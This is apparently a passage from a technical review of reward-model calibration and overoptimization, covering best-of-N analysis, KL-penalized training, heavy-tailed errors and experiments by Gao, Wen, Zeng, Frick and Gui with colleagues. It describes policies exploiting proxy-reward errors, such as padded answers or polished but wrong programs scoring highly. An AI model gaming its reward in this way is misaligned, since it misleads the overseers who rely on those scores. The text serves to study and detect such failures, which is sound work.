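A pairwise check groups comparisons by the difference between two scores, so it pools pairs from the top of the scale with pairs from the bottom. Errors in the two places can cancel. In this example, a reward model gives only three scores, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards shown:

| Score | Share of answers | True reward |
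|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0 |
| 1 | 14% | 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 2 |

For pairs whose scores differ by 2, the model correctly predicts that people will prefer the higher-scored answer 88 percent of the time. For pairs that differ by 1, it predicts 73 percent. People prefer an answer scored 1 to an answer scored 0 in 98 percent of cases, but they prefer an answer scored 2 to an answer scored 1 in only 12 percent. Since 71 percent of the pairs that differ by 1 compare scores of 1 and 0, the overall rate for these pairs is 73 percent, as predicted.

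The reward model can be overoptimized even though its ECE is zero. The average true reward rises from 1.06 for a single answer to 2.15 for best-of-6. Between best-of-6 and best-of-16, it falls to 2.02 while the average score rises from 1.77 to 1.99. At best-of-16, the best answers, which have a true reward of 4, have almost disappeared from the output.

Conversely, a reward model can meet the premise, so that optimizing against it is safe, and still look overconfident on the pairwise check. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed around the scores with a standard deviation of √2. For a score difference of 1.1, the model predicts a preference rate of 75 percent, but the actual rate is only about two thirds. The true differences average 1.1, but the sigmoid flattens the large ones, which pulls the average rate toward one half.

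Measuring calibration over pooled prompts can hide a complete failure. Suppose every answer is correct (R = 1) on half of the prompts, which are easy, and wrong (R = 0) on the other half, which are hard. On easy prompts, a judge gives 80 percent of answers a score of 0.8 and the rest 0.2. On hard prompts, the proportions are reversed. Over all prompts, 80 percent of answers that score 0.8 are correct, as are 20 percent of those that score 0.2, so the judge appears perfectly calibrated. Best-of-16 raises the average score from 0.50 to 0.79, but half of the selected answers are still wrong, because the scores carry no information about which answer to a given prompt is better. For calibration to prevent overoptimization, it has to hold within each prompt, or at least at each quantile of the scores within a prompt.

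Training a policy can fail in a way that best-of-N doesn't. The ideal policy keeps the reference policy's relative odds for any two answers with the same score, but training may favour one of them. Suppose that nine in ten of the reference policy's answers with a score of 3 are good and worth 3.33, and that the tenth is padded with repeated text and worth nothing. Their average worth is 3, as calibration requires. If the policy happens to learn padding first, it may reach a score of 3 only with padded answers, and its true reward is then zero. Its KL divergence is only log 10, or about 2.3, higher than that of a policy that keeps the original mix of answers scoring 3. With a β of 0.1, this lowers the training objective by 0.23 points. A training run that comes within a quarter of a point of the optimum can therefore still produce a policy with a true reward of zero.

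Even a change in sampling settings can break the derivation. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) studies policies that raise the reference policy's probabilities to a power, which amounts to changing its temperature, and then reweight by score. An answer's weight then also depends on how probable it was under the reference policy. A reward model that meets the premise for answers sampled at one temperature may therefore not meet it at another.

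Finally, average error and ECE can miss a defect among the highest-scoring answers. If true rewards and scores both lie between 0 and 1, a defect confined to the top 1 percent of answers can add at most 0.01 to the average error. Only about 2 percent of random pairs contain such an answer, so the effect on ECE is similarly small. Even a perfectly calibrated model has a larger ECE than this on 1,000 pairs, as the earlier table of noise levels shows. But best-of-64 returns an answer from the top 1 percent whenever at least one of its 64 draws falls there, which has probability 1 − 0.99^64, or 47 percent.

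### The curve that decides what best-of-N returns

Gui and colleagues put the relevant information into one curve. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at score quantile u, computed within each prompt and averaged over prompts. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

This is step 2 of the derivation with the best-of-N weight written out. The value of one more draw takes a simpler form:

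V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u)

An additional answer matters only if it outscores the best of the first N. The selection then moves from the old best's quantile to the new one's, and the gain or loss is the change in the curve between them. This move crosses a given quantile u if the first N answers all fall below u, with probability u^N, and the new one lands above it, with probability 1 − u. The product u^N·(1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N+1), so the effect of a 65th draw depends mostly on how the curve rises or falls around the 98.5th percentile.

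Since the product is never negative, more draws can make best-of-N worse only if the curve of true reward against score quantile falls somewhere. A curve that never falls is a much weaker requirement than the premise of the derivation, because the curve can otherwise have any shape and scale. Gui and colleagues also prove that V(N) can't have more turns than the curve. If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) has a single peak too, and a developer can safely stop at the first draw that fails to help.

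The defect in the top 1 percent can start to do damage early. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true reward equals the score up to 0.99 and is zero above it. The integral is then V(N) = N/(N+1) · 0.99^(N+1).

| N | True reward without the defect | True reward with the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 128 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

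Gui and colleagues prove that a defect in the top share δ of answers can change V(N) by at most about N·δ times the range of true rewards, so its effect is hard to see while N is far below 1/δ. Further draws can still become counterproductive in that range. Without the defect, an extra draw adds only about 1/N² to the true reward, and the growing risk of hitting the defect subtracts about δ per draw. The two effects balance when N is close to 1/√δ, so the best N in this example is about 10, while 1/δ is 100.

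Khalaf and colleagues earlier used the same integral to find the N at which the true reward peaks. They describe four patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Their theorem rules out any other pattern for every bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose the curve is 0 up to the median, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 again up to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. The true reward of best-of-N then rises to 0.93 at N = 6, drops to about 0.05 near N = 470, and climbs back to 0.63 by N = 10,000. With such a curve, stopping at the first draw that fails to help may miss a later improvement, and a single peak in a plot doesn't rule out further turns at larger N.

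Their experiments do show how much a small defect matters. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and used a trained reward model's scores as the proxy reward. They set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the highest scores, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. With the defect limited to the top 5 percent, once N reached about 50, best-of-N did worse than a softer rule that picks one of the N answers at random, favoring those with higher scores. With its best setting, the softer rule raised the expected true reward by 10 percent. Finding that setting, or the best N, requires a sample of answers with known true rewards.

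### How the tails of the errors shape the curve

Whether the curve turns down depends on how often large errors occur. Gui and colleagues analyse scores of the form S = R + error, where the true reward R is bounded and the error is independent of it. An extremely high score can come from a good answer with a large error or from a bad answer with a slightly larger one. Such a score is evidence of a good answer only if the slightly larger error is noticeably rarer.

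Take answers that are correct (R = 1) half the time and wrong (R = 0) otherwise. For a wrong answer to score s, the error has to be s, whereas a correct answer needs an error of only s − 1. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an answer with a given score is correct, here for three kinds of error with scale 1:

| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
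|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

Gaussian errors become rare so quickly that an answer with an extreme score is almost certainly correct, so best-of-N keeps improving. Laplace errors become rarer at a constant rate, with each increase of 1 in the error making it e times less likely, and best-of-N levels off. Student-t errors have heavy tails, so very large errors are not much rarer than large ones. An extreme score then gives almost no information about the answer, and the average true reward of best-of-N eventually returns to that of a random answer.

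In the Gaussian case, improvement is guaranteed but can be very slow. If true rewards vary continuously up to a maximum, the shortfall from that maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N). Once N is large, halving the shortfall requires raising N to the fourth power, for instance from 16 draws to 65,536. In the heavy-tailed case, true reward peaks at a small N. For the correct-or-wrong example, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and between 22 and 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes these numbers.

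They also show that adding even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors to Gaussian ones eventually causes a return to the average. A smaller share only delays it. A set of 64 answers per prompt can therefore show that best-of-64 is still improving, but not that best-of-1,000 will be.

Independence matters as much as the tails. If the errors are Gaussian but larger for some answers than for others, the answers with the largest errors make up most of the extreme scores, regardless of quality. Suppose half of the answers are correct, as before, and errors have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones. The reward model scores the correct answer higher in a respectable 67 percent of mixed pairs. But 69 percent of answers with a score of 1 are correct, compared with 45 percent of those with a score of 3 and 1.5 percent of those with a score of 5. Best-of-3 returns a correct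 answer 59 percent of the time, best-of-16 40 percent, and best-of-64 only 16 percent, compared with 50 percent for choosing at random.

This pattern seems plausible for real reward models. Competent answers tend to resemble one another and the training data, while bad answers can be bad in many unfamiliar ways, so the reward model's errors on bad answers may well vary more. As before, no correction that preserves the order of the scores would help. Replacing each score with the average true reward of answers at that score would reorder the answers and solve the problem, but it requires labels for answers that ordinary test sets mostly lack.

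### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

A KL penalty doesn't remove the danger of overoptimization. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy behaves like the reference policy most of the time and occasionally gives an answer with an extremely high score.

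For example, suppose a fraction 1/t³ of the reference policy's answers score above t, and a new policy raises their total probability to 1/t. For any large t, the average score rises by more than 1, while the KL divergence is about (2·log t − 1)/t, which is 0.08 for t = 100 and 0.013 for t = 1,000. Unless the true reward is also heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can't have a much higher true reward, so nearly all of the increase in score is error.

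The paper also proves that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the ideal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Selecting answers above a rising score threshold instead of using a KL penalty gives the same contrast between light and heavy tails, under slightly stronger assumptions.

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and found an approximately normal distribution. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1 percent of answers would produce a KL divergence of about 13 but raise the average score by less than 0.03. This suggests that the scores have light tails, but the search covered only a small part of the possible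 answers, and a sample of 16,000 can't rule out rare extreme errors.

If the errors are light-tailed, their tails alone can't explain why the true reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes the fall mainly to dependence between error and true reward, as in the example where wrong answers have larger errors. A policy that favors answers with large errors may mostly produce answers with features that people dislike.

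The paper's example of errors that depend on true reward also shows that unbiased errors guarantee little. True rewards have a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 have Gaussian errors with mean zero, and all other answers have no error. The errors are therefore light-tailed and unbiased at every level of true reward. But extreme scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers, because a large error is much more common than an equally extreme true reward. The paper says the average true reward of answers above a score threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, because the better mediocre answers need slightly smaller errors to pass the threshold. A weaker conclusion still holds, that selecting for higher scores eventually raises the average true reward by only a limited amount, whereas with independent Gaussian errors the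 average would grow without limit.

### Whether low pairwise calibration error is necessary or sufficient

A reward model can resist overoptimization under best-of-N without low pairwise calibration error, because inflating its scores doesn't change which answers best-of-N returns. It can even meet the full premise of the derivation and still look overconfident on pairs.

Calibration is also not sufficient to prevent overoptimization. The reward model with three scores had an ECE of zero, but the true reward still fell after N = 6. Requiring high accuracy or resolution as well would not solve the problem, because a defect in the top 1 percent of answers barely affects either measure.

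Under a KL penalty with a fixed β, pairwise calibration gives some protection against overoptimization because it keeps inflated scores from weakening the penalty. It doesn't protect against overoptimization when true quality starts to fall as scores get higher. In that case, even if the score scale is accurate on ordinary pairs, training still pushes the policy toward bad answers with high scores.

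Best-of-N requires a weak form of tail calibration. Within each prompt, the average true reward must not fall as the score rises, at least over the quantiles that N draws are likely to reach. Gui and colleagues propose a simple statistic for this, the average true reward of the highest-scored answers minus the average over all answers. A negative value means that the top answers are worse on average than random ones. The share of answers counted as highest-scored has to match N. In the example with the defective top 1 percent, the statistic is +0.37 for the top eighth and −0.49 for the top hundredth, so only the narrower version reveals the problem that would affect best-of-64.

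A positive value doesn't prove that the curve is still rising, so the developer should also compare narrower and wider groups. The developer can keep labelling costs down by scoring many answers, which takes little compute, and labelling only those with the highest scores. For example, drawing 100 answers to each of 500 prompts and labelling the highest-scored answer to each gives 500 labels from the region that matters, compared with about 5 from labelling 500 answers at random.

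## Whether calibration has predicted overoptimization in experiments

The checkpoint tests of 2020 and 2022 showed that a reward model's predictions can fail as a policy trains against it, but they can't show whether better calibration would have prevented the failure. Testing that requires measuring several reward models before optimization and comparing which measurements predict what happens afterwards. Only a few studies have done this, and most used optimizers that ignore the scale of the scores, which is the part of calibration that is easiest to get wrong and to correct.

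### Measuring resistance with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, a set-up that later studies have borrowed. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of these pairs, optimized a policy against each proxy, and treated the gold score as the true reward.

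They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and found that two simple curves fitted it:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (g − h·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (g − h·log d)

The gold reward is set to zero for the reference policy, and g and h are fitted separately for each method. A larger g means a faster initial improvement, and a larger h means an earlier decline. For best-of-N, the curve peaks at d = g/(2h) with a height of g²/(4h), and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving h doubles both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at d = e^(g/h − 1) and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at N = 60,000, so the test checked a prediction made in advance.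 The reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to the reference policy, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies had smaller values of h, and h changed smoothly enough with proxy size to predict the peak in gold reward for one size from the others. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

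Pairwise calibration could hardly have affected these results. The labels recorded every preference as certain, even for pairs that the gold model scored almost equally, so the proxies' probabilities were off. Gao and colleagues corrected this by rescaling the proxies' scores, but only after the experiments. Rescaling does not change which response best-of-N selects. Nearly all the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the scale of the scores could matter only by changing the size of the training steps, and the optimization algorithm largely compensates for that.

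Runs with a penalty had no higher gold reward at a given KL divergence than runs without one. The penalty only made training stop earlier on the same curve. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If the result holds more widely, inflated scores under a fixed penalty coefficient β move the policy too far along the curve but don't lower it.

The study also briefly tested whether two proxies with the same validation loss resist optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. It found weak evidence that they do at N = 1,000. The loss is the log-loss, which falls when either calibration or resolution improves, so even strong evidence would not have shown which of them matters.

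### A direct test of calibration error

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, included ECE among the metrics they tested. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gold reward gained from optimizing against the proxy by the gain from optimizing against the gold model itself. A ratio of 1 means that no gold reward was lost by using the proxy.

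They optimized with best-of-N and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using prompts from RewardBench. The table shows how well several metrics, measured beforehand on five answers per prompt, predicted the ranking of the proxies by their results after optimization. The figures are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when the rankings are identical.

| Metric | Best-of-N | PPO |
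|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation with the gold scores (Kendall) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| ECE | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Measured this way, ECE was nearly useless as a predictor. This is the most direct evidence against using it to choose a reward model, and it is convincing for these two optimizers. But neither optimizer depends on the scale of the scores. Best-of-N uses only their order, and Wen and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, so doubling every score would leave the best policy unchanged. As the formula for flipped labels showed, flipping labels mainly shrinks a reward model's probabilities toward one half, so much of the variation in ECE among the ten models probably came from differences in scale. The study didn't test training with a fixed β, where pairwise calibration should matter most.

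The 90 combinations also come from just ten reward models, which differ only in their share of flipped labels. This makes accuracy a better predictor than it would be among reward models with different data and architectures, since flipping more labels both lowers accuracy and worsens the policies.

Even so, accuracy left a good deal unexplained. Wen and colleagues worked out what it should predict if a proxy's score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. They solved the resulting equations numerically, but there is a simple formula. If a proxy orders a share A of random pairs correctly, the fraction of its score gain that is real is

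sin²(π × (A − ½))

An accuracy of 65 percent gives 0.21, 75 percent gives 0.50 and 90 percent gives 0.90. In this case a developer could determine a proxy's resistance from its accuracy alone, and the true reward would never fall, as with the independent Gaussian errors discussed earlier. Gao and colleagues made the same argument about their own results and concluded that the declines they observed must have another cause. They suspected that the cause was answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

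The best-of-N results of Wen and colleagues also departed from the formula. When the gold reward model was the one trained on unflipped labels, the gold reward hardly fell as N grew. When it was another of the ten models, the gold reward fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. A second measurement could therefore help accuracy predict overoptimization, though ECE on pairs doesn't appear to be the right one.

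The same researchers also built test sets from answers at different positions in the gold ranking and checked which sets gave the most informative accuracy. The best sets paired a highly ranked answer with a middling one for PPO, and a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N. The researchers attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the policy's answers further up the ranking. If they are right, the test should concentrate more on good answers the more a developer intends to optimize.

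### Lower calibration error and better policies

An earlier paper, *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023), reached the opposite conclusion about ECE. Zeng, Dai and colleagues trained reward models on five preference datasets at once and found that the models' scores became too extreme. Their method, MORE, reweights the datasets in every training batch to minimize the combined gradient at the model's final layer. MORE gave about the same accuracy as simply mixing the datasets, but a lower ECE.

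To test whether this helped a policy, they sampled four answers per prompt from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and trained Alpaca on the answer that the reward model scored highest. GPT-4 then compared the policy trained using each MORE reward model with the one trained using its ordinary counterpart.

| Base of the reward model | ECE, mixed data | ECE, MORE | MORE policy wins / ties / loses |
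|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.018 | 0.011 | 44% / 22% / 34% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.015 | 0.008 | 45% / 21% / 34% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 0.028 | 0.014 | 45% / 23% / 32% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that reward models with lower ECE work better for alignment and suggest ECE as a key metric. The experiment can't support this because the policy's training data depended only on which of four answers scored highest. Correcting the scale of the ordinary reward models' scores would have lowered their ECE without changing any training examples. MORE must have won because it ranked a different answer first on some prompts. It changed what the reward models learned from each dataset, which may have improved both ranking and calibration, but then the lower ECE is a side effect of that improvement.

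The ECE values are also close to the score of about 0.01 that even a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on 5,000 pairs with ten bins. All three comparisons point the same way, but that would happen one time in four even if MORE made no difference. A second measure, perplexity, is low when a model assigns a text high probability. It was better for the MORE policies on helpfulness data but better for the others on harmlessness data.

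Choosing the best of four answers is very light optimization. The study compared policies only at this setting and didn't look for a point where further optimization does harm, so its results show policy quality after mild training, not overoptimization. The paper acknowledges that other training methods need separate tests.

### Human votes on policies from nine reward models

Frick and colleagues used each of nine well-known reward models to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by direct preference optimization, then had people judge the resulting policies. For each of 8,000 prompts, the training pair was the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 16 and one at a randomly chosen rank. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena alongside three unmodified models and collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

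The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below 1178, but the 95 percent intervals extend about 10 points on either side, so training with those four reward models made no detectable difference to voters' preferences.

Accuracy on people's pairwise choices predicted these scores best of all the metrics Frick and colleagues had computed beforehand, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompts, which makes sense if a policy can exploit any weak area. But a correlation of 0.77 from only nine independent cases has a 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many metrics makes the correlation look higher than it would be in a new experiment. Accuracy on the older RewardBench,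 which has curated labels, was negatively correlated with the Arena scores, so the choice of test data can matter more than the choice of metric.

The study's Brier score measures how confidently and correctly a reward model ranks 20 chatbots after judging their answers to many prompts, not how accurate its preference probabilities are. Each pair of chatbots appears in about 84 of the 16,038 comparisons, so errors on individual prompts largely average out. Athene-RM-70B scores 0.07 on this measure, but its accuracy on individual votes is 67 percent. At that accuracy, a pairwise Brier score would be at least 0.08, because each wrong prediction has a squared error of at least 0.25. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the Brier score defined earlier would predict a policy's quality.

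Overoptimization was also unlikely because the reward models scored only answers from the untrained copy, never the new kinds of answers the policy learned to write. Frick and colleagues say that other training methods may carry more risk. Because the training pairs depended only on ranks, rescaling the scores would again have had no effect.

No study has tested whether calibration on RewardBench 2 predicts overoptimization. Thies and colleagues measured calibration on that benchmark but trained no policies, and they left the effect of calibration on training to future work. They found that a reward model's ECE tracks its overall RewardBench 2 score more closely than its score in any single category. Gui and colleagues report that the benchmark's developers linked accuracy on it to results with best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

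Because calibration correlates with accuracy, and accuracy with policy quality, calibration would correlate with policy quality even if it contributed nothing. For example, if the first correlation is 0.8, the second is 0.77, and calibration has no separate effect, calibration will correlate with policy quality at about 0.6. A study that reported only that correlation would seem to show that calibration matters a lot. Comparing reward models of equal accuracy avoids this problem.

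### An audit of the highest-scored answers

The best evidence on tail calibration comes from Gui and colleagues, who turned their analysis of best-of-N into a procedure that a developer can run on a fixed set of answers. The procedure requires K answers to each prompt, each scored by the reward model and labelled for quality.

1. Split the prompts into two halves, with the same mix of policies in each.
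2. On the first half, calculate the statistic from the previous section: how much better the highest-scored eighth of the answers to each prompt are than the average answer.
3. If the result is negative, calculate the true reward of best-of-N at several values of N and adopt the best N as a cap. Otherwise, keep the full N.
4. On the second half, measure how much the cap gains or loses compared with the full N.
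5. Swap the halves and repeat.

Step 3 doesn't require any sampling. If c(j) is the average quality of the answers with the jth lowest score, then drawing N of the K answers at random and keeping the highest-scored gives an expected quality of

Σ c(j) × C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), summed over j from N to K

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that the answer at rank j is drawn and all the others drawn rank below it. For example, suppose there are four answers and, from the lowest score to the highest, they are wrong, right, right and wrong. The expected share of right answers is 0.5 for one draw, 0.5 for two, 0.25 for three and 0 for four, so the procedure would cap N at 1 or 2.

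Gui and colleagues applied this to the correctness data that Frick and colleagues had published, with 32 answers per prompt from four policies, on five tasks. They used 13 reward models, and in 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the highest-scored answers were better than average. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems.

| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Top eighth minus average | Best N | Share correct lost by N = 32 |
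|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |

For four of the six reward models, any use of best-of-N was worse than picking an answer at random. InternLM2-7B was one of the four, even though the policy that Frick and colleagues trained with it came third of nine in people's votes. A reward model can evidently improve general chat while choosing programs badly. The wrong programs that received top scores looked more polished than other wrong ones. They were about 13 percent longer and more likely to contain documentation, but less likely to contain examples or tests.

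Gui and colleagues tested how well the audit predicts whether a cap will help. A cap chosen on one half produced a clear gain on the other in nine of 130 cases, eight of them on MBPP+. They measured prediction by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the cap helped had a worse value of the predictor beforehand than a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The audit's statistic had an AUC of 0.983 and low ranking accuracy had 0.972, a difference they describe as well within sampling error. The spread of the highest scores, which can be measured without labels, did worse than guessing.

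The table shows why accuracy did so well. None of the six reward models ranked programs much better than chance, and four did worse. Their errors occurred throughout the ranking, so checking accuracy on programming problems would also have revealed them. None of the 65 combinations included the dangerous case described earlier, in which a reward model is accurate on ordinary pairs and wrong only at the top. With 32 answers per prompt, the audit would also have missed a defect in the top 1 percent.

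That case appears in their simulations. In one, the errors were normally distributed but larger for worse answers. The simulated reward model ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly, but the true reward peaked at N = 32 and had fallen by 0.6 at N = 512, on a scale from about −1.7 to 1.7. It is unclear how often this happens in real reward models.

A larger experiment with real reward models found few declines. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school mathematics problems, and scored them with four reward models. With both the question and answer visible, no reward model showed a decline distinguishable from noise. One model did show a decline when it was given only the answer, placed where the user's message normally goes. Its true reward peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 0.06 at N = 256. The share of correct answers among its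 top 1 percent went from 5 points above average to 3 points below. Replacing the question with a placeholder, in the normal format, produced no such decline. The unusual format may therefore have caused much of the decline, so a developer should run an audit in exactly the format that will be used later.

A cap helped mainly in the six combinations that failed, where it raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.092, compared with 0.0085 across all 65 combinations. A softer selection rule, similar to the one that Khalaf and colleagues tested, did about equally well, with gains of 0.092 and 0.0068. The audit also identifies where the problem occurs and the N at which it begins.

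This information applies only to the policy whose answers were audited. On MBPP+, the top answers that Eurus-7B picked from Llama 3 8B were 13 points better than average, but those it picked from Claude 3 Haiku were 13 points worse. The statistic is also noisy. Its standard error on half of the MBPP+ prompts (about 250) is roughly 0.02 or 0.03, so the values for Eurus-7B and Skywork-Llama-8B are hard to distinguish from zero.

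Correctness tests could label every answer in this study. For qualities that only people can judge, labelling 32 answers to each of hundreds of prompts would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to have people compare one of the highest-scored answers to each prompt with a random answer to the same prompt. If they prefer the random answer more than half the time, the highest-scored answers are worse than average in the same sense as in step 2.

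### An experiment that would separate calibration from accuracy

None of these experiments with trained reward models varies tail calibration while holding ranking accuracy fixed. A suitable experiment would compare reward models with the same ranking accuracy but different tail calibration, optimize against each at several strengths, and judge the results with new labels.

A pilot with a gold reward model could artificially create two proxies of equal accuracy. It would start with a pool of 1,000 answers to each prompt, score them with one proxy, and make two altered copies of the scores. The first copy gives the highest scores to ten poor answers to every prompt. As in the earlier example of a defective top 1 percent, this affects few random pairs, so accuracy falls by at most 2 percentage points. The second copy reverses the order of the lowest-scored answers, in a block just wide enough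 to lower accuracy by the same amount. The two copies are then equally accurate, but only the first has its defect among the highest-scored answers, which best-of-N is more likely to return as N grows. Best-of-4 returns one of the ten poor answers about 4 percent of the time, and best-of-256 about 92 percent.

The pilot would confirm the arithmetic and show how large a defect must be for an audit to detect it, but it can't show whether real reward models of equal accuracy differ enough in their tails to matter. To test that, a researcher would train a few dozen reward models on different samples of comparisons, some of which include best-of-64 answers, and look for pairs with nearly equal accuracy but clearly different audit statistics. Picking extreme values out of many measurements exaggerates the differences, so the researcher should measure the chosen models again on separate labels before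 optimizing against them.

Reinforcement learning needs one more control, because the spread of a reward model's scores affects how fast a policy moves. Under the ideal solution to the KL-penalized problem, a small increase in 1/β changes two averages at these rates, both calculated over the current policy's answers to a prompt:

rate of change of the average score = variance of the scores

rate of change of the average true reward = covariance of true reward and score

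If a reward model's scores barely differ within a prompt, its preference probabilities have little sharpness, and it hardly moves the policy at a given β. It may then look resistant to overoptimization only because little optimization has taken place. Comparing the matched models at equal KL divergence, as well as at equal β, guards against this mistake. The second rate also identifies the onset of overoptimization, because the true reward starts to fall when higher scores go with lower quality among the answers the policy now gives.

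The same runs could test pairwise calibration. Each reward model would be used to train two policies at the same fixed β, one on scores rescaled by a fitted temperature and the other on double those scores. If inflated scores only weaken the KL penalty, the second policy should match one trained on the rescaled scores with half the β. If it performs worse at the same KL divergence, that would mean miscalibration does harm in some other way.

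People should then compare the policies from two matched reward models on prompts that were not used in training or selection. With 1,000 prompts, this comparison would detect a 54 or 55 percent preference for one policy about 80 percent of the time. One matched pair is not enough, because two reward models always differ in other ways. With six pairs, the model with the better tail would win all six or lose all six by chance about 3 percent of the time. Testing six pairs at four optimization strengths, with 1,000 comparisons each, would take 24,000 votes per optimization method, about twice as many as Frick and colleagues collected.
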